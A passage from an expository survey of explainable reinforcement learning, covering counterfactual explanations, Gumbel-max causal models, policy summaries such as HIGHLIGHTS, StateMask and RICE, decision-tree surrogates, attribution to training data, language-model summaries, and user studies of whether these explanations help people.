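The first term grows as the output moves away from $y'$, the second measures the distance from $x$ to $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Every variable outside the explanation keeps its value. The search doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world, and anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the model on $x'$.

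### Three questions in one

The same search works on a single step of an agent's run, where it looks for a similar state in which the policy would choose another action. But the agent may be unable to reach that state. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives a chess example. A method built for classifiers was used to find a position in which a certain move would be best. It returned one that looked very similar to the original but that the players could not reach from it under the rules.

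The cancelled ticket has a similar problem. Suppose someone corrects the agent's note to "non-refundable" just before step 9. The agent no longer cancels, but its context still contains a promised refund and a customer's confirmation, which it probably wouldn't have obtained with the correct note. Correcting the note at step 3 avoids this contradiction, but then the agent makes a different promise, the customer gives a different reply, and chance events such as an outage may also turn out differently.

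"What if" can therefore mean at least three things:

| What changes | Question about the ticket | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The state at one moment | Would the agent have cancelled at step 9 if its note had said "non-refundable"? | Nothing, since the answer is the action at step 9 |
| One action | What if it had written the right note at step 3 and carried on under the same policy? | The agent and the customer react to the new note |
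| The whole policy | What if it always reread the fare rule before promising a refund? | Any step may differ, including steps before the error |

Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent system accepts questions about a single action and also requests such as "more conservative" control, which amount to a change of policy. Methods that compare whole sequences are still rare, and Saulières found only six. In one, the user proposes one or more actions, and then the agent's own policy takes over.

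### Changing the state

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for altering the screens seen by agents that play Atari games. One network compresses the screen, and training penalizes it if another network can predict the agent's action probabilities from the compressed version. The compressed version therefore keeps the scene but loses whatever determined the action. A generator learns to rebuild the screen from the compressed version and the action probabilities. Given the probabilities for a different action, it draws a similar screen on which the agent would take that action. In one Space Invaders example, an enemy disappears and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

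Olson and colleagues tested the altered screens on people with no expertise in machine learning, who had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as the other. After watching videos, 17 of 30 people chose correctly, and after seeing the altered screens, 27 did. None identified the specific fault from the videos, but 60% did with the screens. Another 30 people saw real screens instead, the closest match among 25 million in which the agent had acted differently. The number who chose correctly fell from 19 to 14, a change that was not statistically significant. Many of the real screens differed from the original in so many ways that people couldn't tell which difference mattered.

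The method was well suited to exposing this fault, because the ship never moved in any of the faulty agent's altered screens. The generator can also draw impossible situations, such as two submarines in Seaquest, where the player has only one. Olson and colleagues set aside the long-term effects of the policy, so their screens explain only the agent's choice at a single moment.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, look only at states that the agent can reach from its current one. Their software builds a tree of possible action sequences and scores each sequence $A$ from state $x$ on three criteria:

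- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, and fewer is better.
- Fidelity depends on how likely the agent is to choose those actions. If an agent prefers a blue key to a red one, "it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is misleading.
- Stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent will choose the desired action once the sequence is complete, given that the environment may change in the meantime.

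Unlike RACCER, GANterfactual-RL generates altered states without regard to how the agent would reach them. In a comparison of the two on a small game about shooting a dragon, the agent chose the requested action in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's states, and 24% of the states broke the rules of the game. RACCER had neither fault, because it follows the rules and discards states that don't produce the requested action. But it found no answer for about a quarter of the requests. Most of those were for actions that a well-trained agent would never need, so finding no answer was often correct.

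In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group. They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a stated preference.

The number of actions is only a rough measure of how hard a change is. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* calls for measures that reflect differences in difficulty, since changing an agent's goal may be harder than changing one feature of its state. RACCER counts every action equally, although chopping down a wall in the dragon game is harder than chopping down a tree. Both methods have also been applied mainly to toy problems. In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* reported that researchers had still applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents only in simplified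 environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

RACCER's answers are about the future and have the form "if you do this now, the agent will do that", which psychologists call a prefactual. Someone investigating a failed run wants to know about the past, where the role of chance is harder to settle.

### New luck or the same luck

In an invented example, a courier robot arrives on time on 60% of days when it takes route A and on 80% when it takes route B. Today it took route A and was late. Would route B have been better?

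An intervention changes the action and draws chance anew, so the answer is 80%. This is the right figure for planning tomorrow's trip. A counterfactual keeps today's chance events, and the fact that the robot was late is evidence about them. Suppose a single traffic level affects both routes. Route A is on time on the 60% of days with the lightest traffic, and route B on the lightest 80%. Because the robot was late, today must be among the worst 40%. Route B copes with half of those days, so the probability that it would have been on time today is

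$$\frac{0.8 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.5.$$

The two answers are the same when averaged over all days. Route B would be on time on the 60% of days when route A is, and on half of the other 40%, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

The figure of 0.5 depends on the assumption about traffic. If roadworks delay each route independently, the figure is 0.8. If route A is slow only when an event draws traffic away from route B, it is 1. All three assumptions fit the same records, in which route A is on time on 60% of days and route B on 80%. More trips would not show which assumption is right, because the robot can take only one route at a time.

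### Gumbel-max models

With two outcomes, it is often reasonable to assume that the better action never does worse under the same luck. This assumption, called monotonicity, gives the answer 0.5. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for a similar rule for any number of outcomes. Their numerical example has four outcomes and can be read as a story about the courier robot. The robot rang the doorbell and ended up leaving the parcel with a neighbour, and the question is what would have happened if it had phoned ahead.

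A computer can simulate either action by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and giving each outcome a stretch of that range as long as its probability. The order of the stretches makes no difference to the probabilities, but it can change the counterfactual:

| Outcome | Rang the bell | Phoned ahead, new luck | Same luck, locker listed before customer | Same luck, customer listed before locker | Same luck, Gumbel-max |
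|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to depot | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left with neighbour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Left in locker | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Handed to customer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |

The parcel went to the neighbour, so the number drawn must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. If the robot had phoned ahead and the number had been the same, the parcel would have ended up in the locker under one ordering and in the customer's hands under the other. The locker is a strange answer, because phoning ahead makes the locker less likely and leaves the neighbour as likely as before.

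Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let $p$ be the probabilities under the real action and $p'$ those under the alternative. If outcome $i$ happened, outcome $j$ can replace it only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

In the example, only handing the parcel to the customer passes, because its probability rises by a factor of 2.5 while the neighbour's stays the same.

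A Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. Each outcome gets a score made up of the logarithm of its probability and a random bonus $g_j$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens:

$$Y = \arg\max_j \,\{\log p_j + g_j\}.$$

To answer a counterfactual question, the software draws many sets of bonuses that would have produced the real outcome, replaces $p$ with $p'$ and checks which outcome now has the highest score. In the courier example, the parcel still goes to the neighbour in 77% of cases. For a whole run, the software repeats this at every step, so the imagined run matches the real one until the actions differ.

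Counterfactual stability is a plausible condition, but Oberst and Sontag stress that data alone can't distinguish a Gumbel-max model from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. Rerunning a simulator with the same random seed doesn't remove the problem, because the definite answer it gives may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the outcomes.

Oberst and Sontag used their model to check a treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 1,000 simulated patients. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the learning software, so the new policy was worse than the original doctor's policy. Standard evaluation methods and the counterfactuals both rated the new policy better, but the counterfactuals also identified individual patients who had died and would supposedly have lived under it. For one of them, the new policy stopped treatment and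 the model predicted a quick discharge, while the full record showed dangerously low glucose. The prediction was specific enough that a doctor with the patient's chart could see why it was wrong.

### Which changes would have been enough?

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use Gumbel-max models to search for a better version of a recorded run that changes at most $k$ actions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, comparing the best result from keeping each recorded action with the best result from using one of the remaining changes there. Because the imagined run may unfold in several ways, the algorithm gives an action for each situation that might arise, and different random draws can lead to different explanations.

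Tsirtsis and colleagues applied their algorithm to records of 73 people in therapy for depression. The actions were the themes that therapists chose for each session, and the outcome was the severity of symptoms over 10 to 20 sessions. For most patients, even the best changes would have made little difference, and only 20% of patients would have improved by more than 3% on average. For one patient, three changes gave an expected improvement of 9.5%. The algorithm mostly replaced sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the symptoms had begun to worsen. A clinical psychologist found this sensible. The researchers acknowledge that the usefulness of such explanations depends crucially on the causal model, and they didn't test the explanations on therapists.

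Their question also differs from the one-action question in the table of ticket examples. Any action that the algorithm leaves unchanged stays as recorded, even if the situation is now different. Under this rule, correcting the airline agent's note at step 3 would not save the customer's seat, because the agent would still promise a refund and cancel. The smallest sufficient change would be to leave out the cancellation at step 9. If the agent can instead react under its own policy, correcting step 3 is enough.

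### Answers that hold under many causal models

Recent work tries to avoid relying on a single causal model. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) found that Gumbel-max models can give odd answers even though they satisfy counterfactual stability. In their example, a step could have led to any of three states and led to the second. From a different starting point, the third state normally has a probability of 0.6, but the Gumbel-max model puts the probability that it would have occurred from there at 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that the third state was possible in the real run and didn't occur, which should not make it more likely in the imagined one.

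One method calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that any compatible causal model allows. With no further assumptions, the range in this example runs from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. If the method also assumes counterfactual stability and a version of monotonicity that excludes the odd result, the range shrinks to exactly 0.6. The method no longer depends on one model, but it still depends on those two assumptions, which data can't test.

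*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) added statistical uncertainty, which comes from estimating probabilities from limited data. One test on a small grid shows how it differs from causal uncertainty. The true expected return of a policy was 333. With probabilities learned from 10,000 runs, the average bounds on its counterfactual return were 183 and 398. A million runs narrowed them to 241 and 389. With the exact probabilities, they were still 249 and 387, a gap that no amount of data can close.

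Lally and colleagues then look for the fewest action changes that would reach a target return on average, even under the least favourable model within their bounds. They describe the result as related to actual causes, but for cases where the run's chance events are unknown. Fewer changes often appeared to be enough under Gumbel-max models. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, policies based on those models had an average worst-case return of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the new method. The comparison favours the new method, which is designed for the worst case, but it also shows how much can depend on the choice of causal model.

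In one of the grid runs, the agent walked into a fire. When allowed one change, the method altered the agent's second action and sent it back towards the start. The agent then usually avoided the fire but never reached the goal. When allowed two changes, the method instead altered the action that had led into the fire, and the agent reached the goal in more than 60% of the imagined runs. Which step such an explanation singles out therefore depends on whether the user compares the failure with a safe run or a successful one.

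## How can thousands of decisions be summarised?

A counterfactual is about one run, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how it behaves in general. Watching every run would take too long. A self-driving car may spend an hour in traffic, and an impatient viewer may miss the few seconds that matter. A summary therefore either selects part of the agent's behaviour or replaces it with something shorter, such as a small set of rules or a few paragraphs of text.

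### Moments when a wrong action would be costly

Sports scouts often judge players from short videos of their games. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, built software that makes similar videos of agents. It treats a state as important if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the expected return:

$$I(s) = \max_a q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a q^\pi(s,a).$$

In a city, a driver who misses a turn can usually take the next one with little delay, so the choice of turn has low importance. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so choosing whether to exit has high importance.

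To summarise agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, the software simulated 50 games and kept the five most important states, replacing the least important of them whenever it found a more important one. Each clip covered 40 steps, including 10 after the important state, because a single frame would have shown too little. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compared each new state with the most similar one in the summary and could replace only that one, so that the video wouldn't show five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. In user studies, both versions helped people pick the better of two agents.

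In an invented example, a car has three possible actions in each of four situations:

| Situation | Expected returns | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| City junction | Turn now 20, turn later 19, circle the block 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Motorway exit | Exit 20, stay in lane 12, pull over 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Quiet road along a cliff | Drive on 20, slow down 19, steer off the cliff −80 | 100 | 1 |
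| Pedestrian in the road | Brake 20, steer round 20, drive on −80 | 100 | 0 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks the exit above the junction, as it should. But it ranks the cliff road, where nothing happens, as high as the pedestrian, because one of the actions available there is terrible. A long drive along the coast could fill the summary with uneventful clips. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when an agent has many possible actions, since the agent will never consider the worst one. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result in a small version of Pac-Man, where the measure picked out positions right beside the food, even though the correct move there is obvious.

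Septon and colleagues instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions. This gives the cliff road a low score, but it gives the situation with the pedestrian a score of zero, because braking and steering around the pedestrian are equally good. Most people would want to see what the car does in that situation.

Averaging the original gap over a whole run can also favour poor runs. *Know your Trajectory* did this with runs collected while an agent was learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The five runs with the highest average gap all lasted until the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. Multiplying the gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal selected runs that averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. The original gap may have favoured long runs because a hovering craft is always one bad action away from a crash. This is not a direct test of HIGHLIGHTS,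 which selects moments rather than whole runs.

A more basic problem is that the importance scores come from the agent's own value estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous will assign similar values to its actions near a ghost, so the summary may omit the moments that would expose this weakness. The clips also don't show how often such situations arise, and Amir and Amir warn that viewers may give single events too much or too little weight.

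Another approach is to choose the examples that best help a reader work out the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, simulated two kinds of reader. One inferred the agent's goals from the examples and planned as the agent would. The other assumed that the agent would act as it had in the most similar example. In a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment, each reader generally reconstructed the policy best from a summary designed for that kind of reader, so how well a summary works for a person can depend on how that person generalises from examples.

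### Steps that can be left to chance

StateMask (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests which of an agent's actions matter by replacing them with random ones, and it doesn't need the agent's value estimates. In Pong, an agent that has just hit the ball towards its opponent can move at random for a while without harm. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, a random move will probably lose the point.

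A second network, the mask, looks at each state $s_t$ and outputs $m_t$, which is 0 or 1:

$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0,\\ \text{a random action} & \text{if } m_t = 1.\end{cases}$$

The agent's policy stays fixed, and reinforcement learning trains only the mask. If $\eta$ is the agent's expected return and $\eta_{\text{mask}}$ is its expected return with the mask in place, the aim is to minimize

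$$\lvert \eta_{\text{mask}} - \eta \rvert.$$

A mask that never intervened would achieve this trivially, so the training also requires the mask to replace at least a set share of the actions. A state's importance is the probability that the trained mask leaves the agent's action there unchanged.

In ten games, the mask changed the agent's return by an average of 5.17% and by at most 14.98%. To check the importance scores, Cheng, Wu and colleagues located the stretch of each run with the most important steps, made the agent act at random during that stretch and then let it finish the game normally. The reward changed more for stretches chosen by StateMask than for those chosen by three earlier methods. The researchers also attacked the agents during the 10% of steps that each method rated most important. In Pong, this reduced the agent's win rate by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask and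 by 63.0 with the next best method. In the board game Connect 4, the reductions were closer, at 35.4 and 33.3 points.

The first of these tests favours StateMask because it measures the effect of random actions, and StateMask learns from that same effect. The scores also don't show whether an important action was good or bad. Two states whose effects on the return cancel out may both look unimportant, because the mask can randomise both without changing the total. A state also gets the same score in a run that succeeded as in one that failed, because the mask depends only on the current state.

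### Training again from the important states

If a few states decide most of the result, they should be good places for an agent to practise. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on agents whose training had stalled. RICE runs the agent, uses a mask to find the most important state in the run and restarts training from there. It does this for only some training runs, usually a quarter or half, and starts the rest normally. StateMask's earlier repair method restarted only from important states, which could make an agent too specialized. RICE also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

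The experiments included a useful control that kept everything else the same but restarted from randomly chosen states that the agent had visited:

| Task | Before | Restarts from random states | Restarts from important states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Simulated driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
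| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |

Higher numbers are better in every row. In the driving task, the choice of states accounted for most of the improvement. For the hopping robot, random restarts had already gained 90 points, and the choice of states added only 15 more. With StateMask's earlier repair method, the driving score fell to 7.6, below where it had started.

These gains show that the selected states are useful for training, but not why a run failed. A state can be crucial to the result even if the agent already acts perfectly there, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues note that the agent learns little from restarting in such a state. RICE also depends on the agent having already visited the states that a good policy would visit.

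RICE uses a simpler mask than StateMask, trained to maximize the return plus a small bonus for every action it replaces, rather than to keep the return the same. This took 16.8% less training time on average and gave similarly faithful scores. But it relies on a random action never being better, on average, than the agent's own. At step 9 of the cancelled ticket, a random action could only improve on the cancellation. RICE's mask would therefore replace the cancellation and score it as unimportant, while StateMask's would tend to keep it, because replacing it would change the return. In line with this, the StateMask paper reports that a mask trained only to maximize the return gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents.

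### Copying the policy into a readable form

Clips and importance scores show when an agent's decisions matter but not the rule behind them. A surrogate policy states such a rule. The most common kind is a decision tree, which checks a series of conditions on the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and then selects an action. A small tree can describe what the agent does in every state it might reach.

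A decision tree can summarise an agent's decisions. The most direct way to build one is to record the agent's runs and train the tree to predict its actions, as in ordinary classification. A tree that is right 99.9% of the time on these records can still do badly when it has to act. Suppose it copies a driving network that always stays in the middle of its lane. The records contain no examples of how to return from the edge of the road, so once a small mistake takes the tree there, it hasn't learned how to recover, and each further mistake takes it into less familiar states.

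In the worst case, the tree errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar states, and at every step after its first mistake. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of errors is then about

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

instead of $\varepsilon T$, as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that means about 5 errors in 100 steps and 19 in 200, where a classifier would make 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the errors.

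A 2011 method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, solves this by letting the current tree drive while the original network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new tree on all of them. When a tree drifts to the edge of the road, the next tree gets examples of how to steer back.

VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, adds information about which mistakes are expensive. DAgger treats every wrong prediction alike, but a small tree can't get everything right. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, VIPER draws its training examples with weights

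$$w(s) = v^{\pi}(s) - \min_a q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy. If that policy always takes the best action, this is the HIGHLIGHTS importance score. In the driving example, the cliff road gets a weight of 100 and the city junction a weight of 2. The gap that misled HIGHLIGHTS is useful here, because a half-trained tree might really steer off the cliff.

After several rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The method relies on a proof by Bastani and colleagues that the total loss over a run equals the number of steps times the average loss per step, if the average covers the states the tree itself visits. The loss at each step is how much worse the tree's action is than following the original policy from there. DAgger's theoretical guarantees don't carry over to decision trees, so VIPER's training procedure is a heuristic. Some networks provide action probabilities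 but no action values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probabilities, so the weights reflect how unlikely the network is to choose an action, which may differ from how much reward that action would lose.

VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that they don't achieve the best balance between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree performs poorly if no small tree can approximate the original policy well.

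A surrogate can also be a program, as in Verma and colleagues' 2018 work on programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning. A program can express a rule such as "steer in proportion to the distance from the centre of the lane" in one line, while a tree would need a separate branch for each range of distances. For agents with memory, Danesh and colleagues (2021) used finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and rules for moving between them. A robot that has to fetch a key might have one state for searching and another for carrying the key to the door. A tree whose only input is the current camera image couldn't tell these states apart if the key were out of view.

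People can use a surrogate tree in two ways. If they run the tree in place of the network, it describes the decisions exactly because it makes them, but it may perform worse than the network did. If they keep the network, the tree explains it only where the two agree, and even there the network may rely on different features, as with the trees in distal explanations. The two are likely to disagree in unusual states, which are often the ones that need explaining.

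### Tracing a decision to training data

The methods so far describe what an agent has learned. Another approach is to ask which experiences taught it. This is easiest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) proposed explaining a decision by finding the recorded runs responsible for it. Their method has four steps:

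1. A neural network turns each recorded run into a list of numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the runs.
3. For each group, the method trains a new policy on all the data except that group.
4. To explain an action in some state, it looks for new policies that would act differently there. If there are several, it chooses the group whose removal changed the data as a whole the least.

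In a grid world, the original agent moved right from one square. An agent trained without one group of eight runs rated all four directions equally good. Several of those runs never came near the square, so a map of the agent's surroundings could not have shown their influence.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated this work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*. They had part of the original code for the grid world and wrote the rest themselves, adding the games Breakout and Q\*Bert. Their results for the four main claims were mixed:

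| Claim | Confirmed in | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a group of runs lowers the agent's estimate of its return | Grid world, Seaquest, Breakout | Contradicted in HalfCheetah (a running robot) and Q\*Bert |
| Each group shows a recognizable behaviour | Grid world | Failed in Seaquest and HalfCheetah; unclear in the other two |
| Runs far from a state influence decisions there | Grid world | Unclear in the other four |
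| People can recognize the responsible runs | None | Unclear, because the studies were too small |

Some failures may reflect missing details of the original experiments and shorter training. But even in the grid world, removing one group of data lowered the estimated expected return only slightly, from 0.307 to between 0.287 and 0.305. The attributions were also unstable. Over five repetitions, one group accounted for an average of 50% of decisions, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concluded that the method's effectiveness was questionable because it did not yet generalize to many environments.

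They also criticized the rule that only one group can be responsible for a decision. Removing one group at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test, so if two groups each teach the agent to avoid lava, neither gets credit.

A whole run may also contain several behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides runs into segments. A neural network learns to represent short stretches of states and actions with a limited set of codes, 16 for a small grid world and 128 for harder tasks. The method then groups codes that are similar or often follow one another, and each group counts as a behaviour. In Seaquest, the groups included moving left, firing from one spot and refilling oxygen.

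To explain an action, the method trains a separate imitator on each behaviour and chooses the behaviour whose imitator's prediction is closest to what the agent did. Rishav and colleagues report high accuracy but give no figures for it. They adjusted one setting to produce groups that people could interpret, but some were still hard to understand. More importantly, their attribution has a different meaning from that of Deshmukh and colleagues, who tested whether the agent would have acted differently without certain data. Rishav and colleagues find the behaviour that an action most resembles, which doesn't show that the agent learned the action from it.

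*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains agents that balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy. It divides runs into overlapping 20-step segments, groups them and trains new policies, leaving out one group at a time. If removing long leaps makes a robot slower but saves energy, the leaps helped to produce its balance between the two goals. But the segments come from runs of the finished agent, and the new policies are smaller networks that learn to imitate those runs. The results therefore show which behaviours an imitator needs, not which experiences trained the original agent.

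### Summaries in words

All these methods leave the reader to combine the pieces into an overall description of the agent's behaviour. SySLLM, presented in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write that description. A captioning program first turns every observation and action into text, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left. The model then receives these captions, a description of the task and instructions to summarize the agent's behaviour.

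For agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, each summary drew on 50 runs. Runs of Crafter, a survival game, could be too long for the model's context, so the software split the captions into parts and had the model summarize each part, then summarize the summaries. Because the model's output varies, SySLLM generates several versions of each summary. It converts each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and picks the version whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range. This avoids both the most generic version and the most unusual one.

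The summaries can be quite specific. In one, a short-sighted agent followed the wall on its right until it met an obstacle. In another, an agent that acted at random picked up and dropped keys without using them. Since the model had the same task description for both, it must have taken at least some of this detail from the runs.

A fluent summary can still be wrong. Admoni and colleagues first compared claims with performance figures. For example, they matched the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door with the agent's 93% success rate. This is weak evidence, because an agent could succeed as often while going to a more distant key. They also matched the claim that the agent "jumps" a gap in a field of lava with a success rate of 100%. MiniGrid agents can't jump, although "jumps" may just be a loose way of saying that the agent crosses safely.

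In the stronger test, six human experts, all graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, watched two minutes of video of each agent they assessed and wrote their own summaries. Admoni and colleagues then broke all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting partial matches as half. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84.0% of the experts' points (recall), and the experts' judgements supported 83.9% of SySLLM's claims (precision). The lowest averages for any one agent were 68.7% for recall and 76.9% for precision. All the experts rejected the claim that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in adjacent tiles.

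Agreement with experts is imperfect evidence that a claim is true. The experts saw only two minutes of each agent, while the model read dozens of runs, so a claim the experts rejected might be true of runs they never saw. A claim made by both the experts and the model might be a shared misreading, as with the saliency maps of Breakout. In a user study, most people preferred SySLLM's summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, but this doesn't show which claims are true.

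A program could check many claims more directly against the logs. For example, it could count how often an agent with two keys in view turns towards the nearer one, and list the exceptions. Testing claims about why an agent acts as it does requires an intervention. One summary said an agent habitually opened the red door before the blue one because it was "optimizing reward accumulation", but the model that wrote the summary could have inferred this from the task description alone. Swapping the doors' positions would show whether the agent responds to their colour or has only learned a route.

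Even a summary that passes such checks can omit the event that someone needs to know about. SySLLM is designed to describe recurring patterns, so it may omit a mistake that occurs in one run out of 50, especially when the model summarises its own summaries. HIGHLIGHTS is more likely to include a rare event, provided the agent's value estimates mark it as important. In the cancelled-ticket example, the agent treated the fare as refundable, so its estimates might not have marked the cancellation as a risk.

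## Do explanations help people predict and judge agents?

Most people preferred SySLLM's written summaries to videos, but people can like an explanation without learning much from it. Researchers test explanations mainly by asking participants to predict an agent's next action, judge agents (for example, by choosing the better of two), rate their satisfaction with the explanation, or show how much they trust the agent. Good results on one of these measures often don't mean good results on another. People who read RACCER's counterfactuals, for instance, predicted an agent's actions better than a comparison group but were no better at choosing between agents.

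### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people, recruited online and split equally into four groups. Everyone watched a StarCraft II agent play. One group saw only the video, and a second also saw simple statements about which features an action was likely to increase. The other two saw causal explanations, either in the standard form or with each action broken into smaller ones. Participants then watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted the agent's next action in each by choosing from a short list.

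The group with standard causal explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with 4.2 for the group with the video alone and 4.5 for the group with simple statements. Both differences were statistically significant. The group with more detailed explanations got 5.1, which was not significantly better than the video alone. Half of the clips required participants to combine causal chains they had seen separately, and they did only slightly worse on these. This suggests they had learned something about the agent's strategy and weren't just matching clips to earlier examples.

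*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported less clear results from a study of 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game and had to attack one of four parts of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

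Participants who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for attacking friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars.

No kind of explanation led to the best predictions throughout, and no group's predictions improved with practice. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some participants with both tried to take account of everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A person can therefore understand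 an agent's priorities and still be unable to work out, in a few minutes, what it will do.

### Judging and comparing agents

Some explanations help people spot a bad agent. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to rely on the hint pixels at the top of the screen. From the videos alone, 68% of the students thought this agent was mainly following the ball. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 68% named the hint pixels, and 58% said the other agent had the more robust strategy. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may have helped, but students who changed their minds generally mentioned the pixels. In both this test and Olson and colleagues' test of altered game screens, a picture of a single moment could reveal the fault.

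Saliency maps helped less when people had to work out an agent's overall strategy. In a 2021 study, 133 people watched summaries of Pac-Man agents with or without such maps, and the maps added little. Septon and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that study, suggest that this is because the maps show what an agent attends to but not how this affects its decision, and because they are hard to read in a moving video.

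Two new studies therefore used reward bars instead of maps and still images instead of videos. In one, 127 people judged highway-driving agents, and in the other, 159 judged Pac-Man agents. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it prioritized speed over keeping to the right-hand lane. Reward bars significantly improved their answers in both studies. Showing moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS instead of random ones helped only in Pac-Man.

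Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the reward bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Among people who saw its reward bars, 55% of those shown HIGHLIGHTS ranked these correctly, compared with 44% of those shown random moments, but the margins of error overlap. Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. The bars display an agent's priorities almost directly, so the result may not extend to other questions, such as when the car is likely to crash.

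Two agents are also hard to compare from separate summaries. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects, so their videos look similar. If the videos show different situations, viewers can't tell what one agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

### Why preference is weak evidence of understanding

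Admoni and colleagues measured preference and understanding in the same study. Their 192 participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a written SySLLM summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary of it. The written summary scored higher on all eight qualities, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and, for each of three agents, had to say which of three short videos showed the agent described. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent, but for one agent, readers of the written summary were more confident than viewers of the video.

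*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the written summaries matched or surpassed the videos on this task. The final results show no significant difference between the two, so they establish neither that the summaries are better nor that the two are equally good.

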